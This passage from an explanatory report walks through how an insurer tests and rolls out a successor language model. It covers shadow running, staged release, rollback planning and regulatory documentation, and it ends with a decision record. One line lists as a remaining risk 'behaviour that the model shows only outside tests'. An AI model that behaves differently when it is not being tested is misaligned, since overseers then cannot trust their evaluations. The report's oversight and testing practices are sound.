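- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better
- 45% said either that performance dropped and the company reworked the application, or that it went back to the original model

The last figure combines two very different outcomes, and Marshall doesn't report them separately. The survey also didn't cover why companies swapped, whether the new model was cheaper, which parts they reworked or whether they used a gateway (software that makes it easy to switch between models). Its question doesn't distinguish a new version from a new vendor.

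The percentages describe respondents, not companies, and people who have struggled with a swap may be more likely to answer. The subgroup that reported a swap may also be small. If 100 people had responded, 47 would have reported a swap, and the 45% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The survey is decent evidence that swaps often take weeks, but the insurer shouldn't treat 45% as its own chance of trouble.

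Marshall's interviews suggest why switching models takes so long. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, said that engineers tailor their software to one model and a new one may behave differently. PayPal decided to rely less on fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples), partly because it has to repeat the training for each new model.

The insurer should therefore start testing an alternative when the notice period begins. Running the 1,000 test letters ten times on Opus 5 would cost about $41 at the prices given earlier. If it began looking only after refusing Opus 5.5, it might have five weeks left for work that often takes longer.

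### Adopting in stages

A staged rollout limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Marshall reports that customers of Tetrate, whose software can choose a model for each request, try this automatic choice with one team first. They make it their default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

The insurer can use three stages:

| Stage | What the new version does | What the insurer watches | What stops the rollout |
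|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, 5 days | Answers every letter, but the harness uses only the old version's answers | Which version is right when only one of them is | The new version is right in fewer than 100 of 200 such letters |
| Small share, 7 days | Handles letters from 2% of customers | The share of letters that clerks redirect, compared with the old version's on the same days | The share is 3 points higher on any day, the week's results can't rule out a 1-point rise, or a wrong refund gets through |
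| Wider release, 9 days at 20% and then everyone | Handles the rest, apart from restricted letters | The same share, plus complaints, cost and refunds per 1,000 letters | Any of the above, or an unexplained rise of a quarter in complaints, cost or refunds |

The first threshold comes from the regression test. The new version was right on about 61% of the letters that only one version sorted correctly, after adjusting for the mix of real mail. It should therefore be right on about 122 of 200 such letters from the shadow run. A result below 100 would occur less than once in 1,000 such runs if live mail resembled the test set, so it would be a strong sign that something had changed. The clerks who judge these letters should not know which version chose each label.

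In the second stage, the new version handles letters from 2% of customers, or about 1,000 a day. If clerks redirect about 8% of them, the comparison with the old version has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points after one day and 0.6 after seven. A small rise in redirected letters on the first day is therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse, and the insurer should stop early only for a large rise or a wrong refund. It should also assign versions by customer, not by letter, so that somebody who writes three times about a claim gets the same version each time.

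### Why agents are hard to run in shadow

Shadow running works well for sorting because a label has no effect until the harness acts on it. For refunds, the insurer has to connect the new version to a dummy refund service, because the customer might get the money twice if both versions could pay.

The dummy can distort the test. If the new version pays $40 through it and then checks the customer's real account, it will find no payment and may try to pay again, which it wouldn't have done in live use. If the old version pays the real refund first, the new version may see that payment and correctly decline to pay, so the log shows a disagreement even though both were right. To prevent these problems, the insurer can give the new version a copy of the account as it stood when the letter arrived, and have the dummy record its payments in that copy.

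A copy can't show how the customer would respond to the new version, though, because the customer sees and answers only what the old version wrote. After the first exchange, the new version is continuing a conversation it might have handled quite differently. The insurer should compare the versions only up to their first message or payment, and rely on the sealed test for longer exchanges.

Even a lookup can have side effects. It might mark a letter as read, count towards a daily limit or trigger a fraud alert because the same record has been opened twice. Before the shadow run, the insurer should list what each tool changes and replace or block any tool that could affect a customer.

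Because of these gaps, even after a clean shadow run, the new version should propose each refund in the next stages and wait for a clerk to approve it.

### A tested way back

OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o in 2025, and in that time the insurer would process 50,000 letters. To go back faster, it needs:

- an old version that still accepts calls, with enough capacity for all the traffic
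- the old prompt, tool definitions and settings, saved together
- a log of which version handled each letter
- somebody on duty who may order the switch without calling a meeting

The settings are easy to overlook. Because Opus 5.5 doesn't accept a custom temperature, engineers may delete that setting from the harness. If the insurer then went back to Opus 4.5, the old version would run at a temperature that nobody had tested.

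The insurer should rehearse switching back to the old version during the 2% stage, when a failure would affect few customers. It moves the customers in that stage back at a busy hour, times the change, checks the model name in the responses and reruns the daily set of 25 letters.

Going back to the old version stops new mistakes but doesn't reverse refunds or recall letters already sent. Staff would use the log to check what the new version had done and correct any mistakes, starting with payments.

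The insurer can return to the old version only until the vendor retires it, and will need a different fallback after that. The new version should be handling all unrestricted traffic at least two weeks before the retirement date, so that the insurer can still switch back if problems appear at full volume.

### What regulated users have to document

In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable requirements, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore can't cite it as the rule for documenting a change of language model. According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

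The principles in the Federal Reserve's guidance still make a useful template. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, even if the vendor withholds code and data. If they urgently need to use it sooner, the guidance describes it as sound practice to tell those affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A vendor's decision to retire the old version could easily create such a need. The guidance also describes an inventory of models, records of exceptions, documented reasons for customising a vendor's model, and "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough influence to change the outcome.

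In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework creates no new requirements, but covers records detailed enough to reconstruct significant AI actions and procedures to suspend a system or reverse harm. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider how serious an action is and how easily it can be reversed. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. The framework doesn't apply to insurers, but this reasoning supports treating the insurer's refund tool separately.

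The rules for medical devices are stricter. Manufacturers normally need a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can avoid this for changes that the FDA has authorised in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

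1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making, testing and releasing it, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The protocol should compare the changed device with both the original and the latest version. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains patient-monitoring software to give fewer false alarms but must keep its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

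The FDA presents these as recommendations, but an authorised plan is legally binding. Departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and so illegal to sell. The FDA (2025) has since reissued the guidance, which still covers monitoring triggers and rollback plans, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

A device built on a vendor's language model fits this system poorly. The plan must describe specific changes in advance, and a manufacturer can't describe a successor that the vendor hasn't announced. Replacing the model would probably require a new submission, which could take longer than the vendor's notice period. Zhou points out that a significant shift in behaviour after a provider's update may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. Manufacturers therefore have more reason than most downstream users to negotiate a long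 notice period in their contracts, or to use an open-weight model they can keep.

### The insurer's decision

Suppose the tests have taken 24 of the 60 days, so it is now 17 December 2026, and Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January. The insurer accepts Opus 5.5 with restrictions. The new version passed the overall test but lost 7 points on letters from bereaved customers, which is too much to accept it without restrictions. Those letters are only 1% of the mail and clerks can handle them, so the insurer doesn't need to refuse the new version altogether.

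Postponing the whole update would leave no time for a staged rollout, but the insurer can postpone the decision on bereavement letters alone. It will run both versions on 960 fresh bereavement letters, the number needed for a 3-point margin, with the extra sentence in the new version's prompt. It has to do this before 22 January, while the old version is still available to sort the same letters.

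The refund tool had no failures in testing, but its failure rate on misleading letters could still be as high as about 1%. A clerk will have to approve each refund the new version proposes until 1,000 in a row have been free of errors, which would put the error rate for ordinary refunds below about 0.3%. If the assistant issues 100 refunds a day, the clerks would reach that number around 16 January on the planned schedule.

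The insurer writes the decision down so that somebody who wasn't there can follow it:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5, because the vendor is retiring Opus 4.5 |
| Decision | Accept with restrictions, 17 December 2026 |
| Sorting | Up 1.5 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.5); passes the 1-point margin |
| Bereavement letters | Down 7 points (−13.4 to −0.6); inconclusive against the 3-point margin |
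| Refunds | One failure in the first 300 misleading letters; none in 300 fresh ones after a fix to the refund service |
| Restrictions | Clerks sort letters that the word search flags and approve every refund that the new version proposes |
| Conditions for lifting them | Bereavement: a pass on 960 fresh letters, and no new losses elsewhere from the changed prompt. Refunds: 1,000 correct proposals in a row |
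| Rollout | Shadow running from 18 December, 2% of customers from 23 December, 20% from 30 December, everyone from 8 January |
| Authority to stop | The duty manager, under the written stop conditions or for any serious harm that they don't cover |
| Way back | Opus 4.5 until 22 January; then Opus 5 for sorting, if it passes the same test, and clerks for refunds |
| Remaining risks | Rare failures, new kinds of letter, and behaviour that the model shows only outside tests |
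| Responsible | The head of customer operations decides; a risk officer who did not build the assistant has challenged the evidence |
| Next review | 18 January, while the old version is still available |
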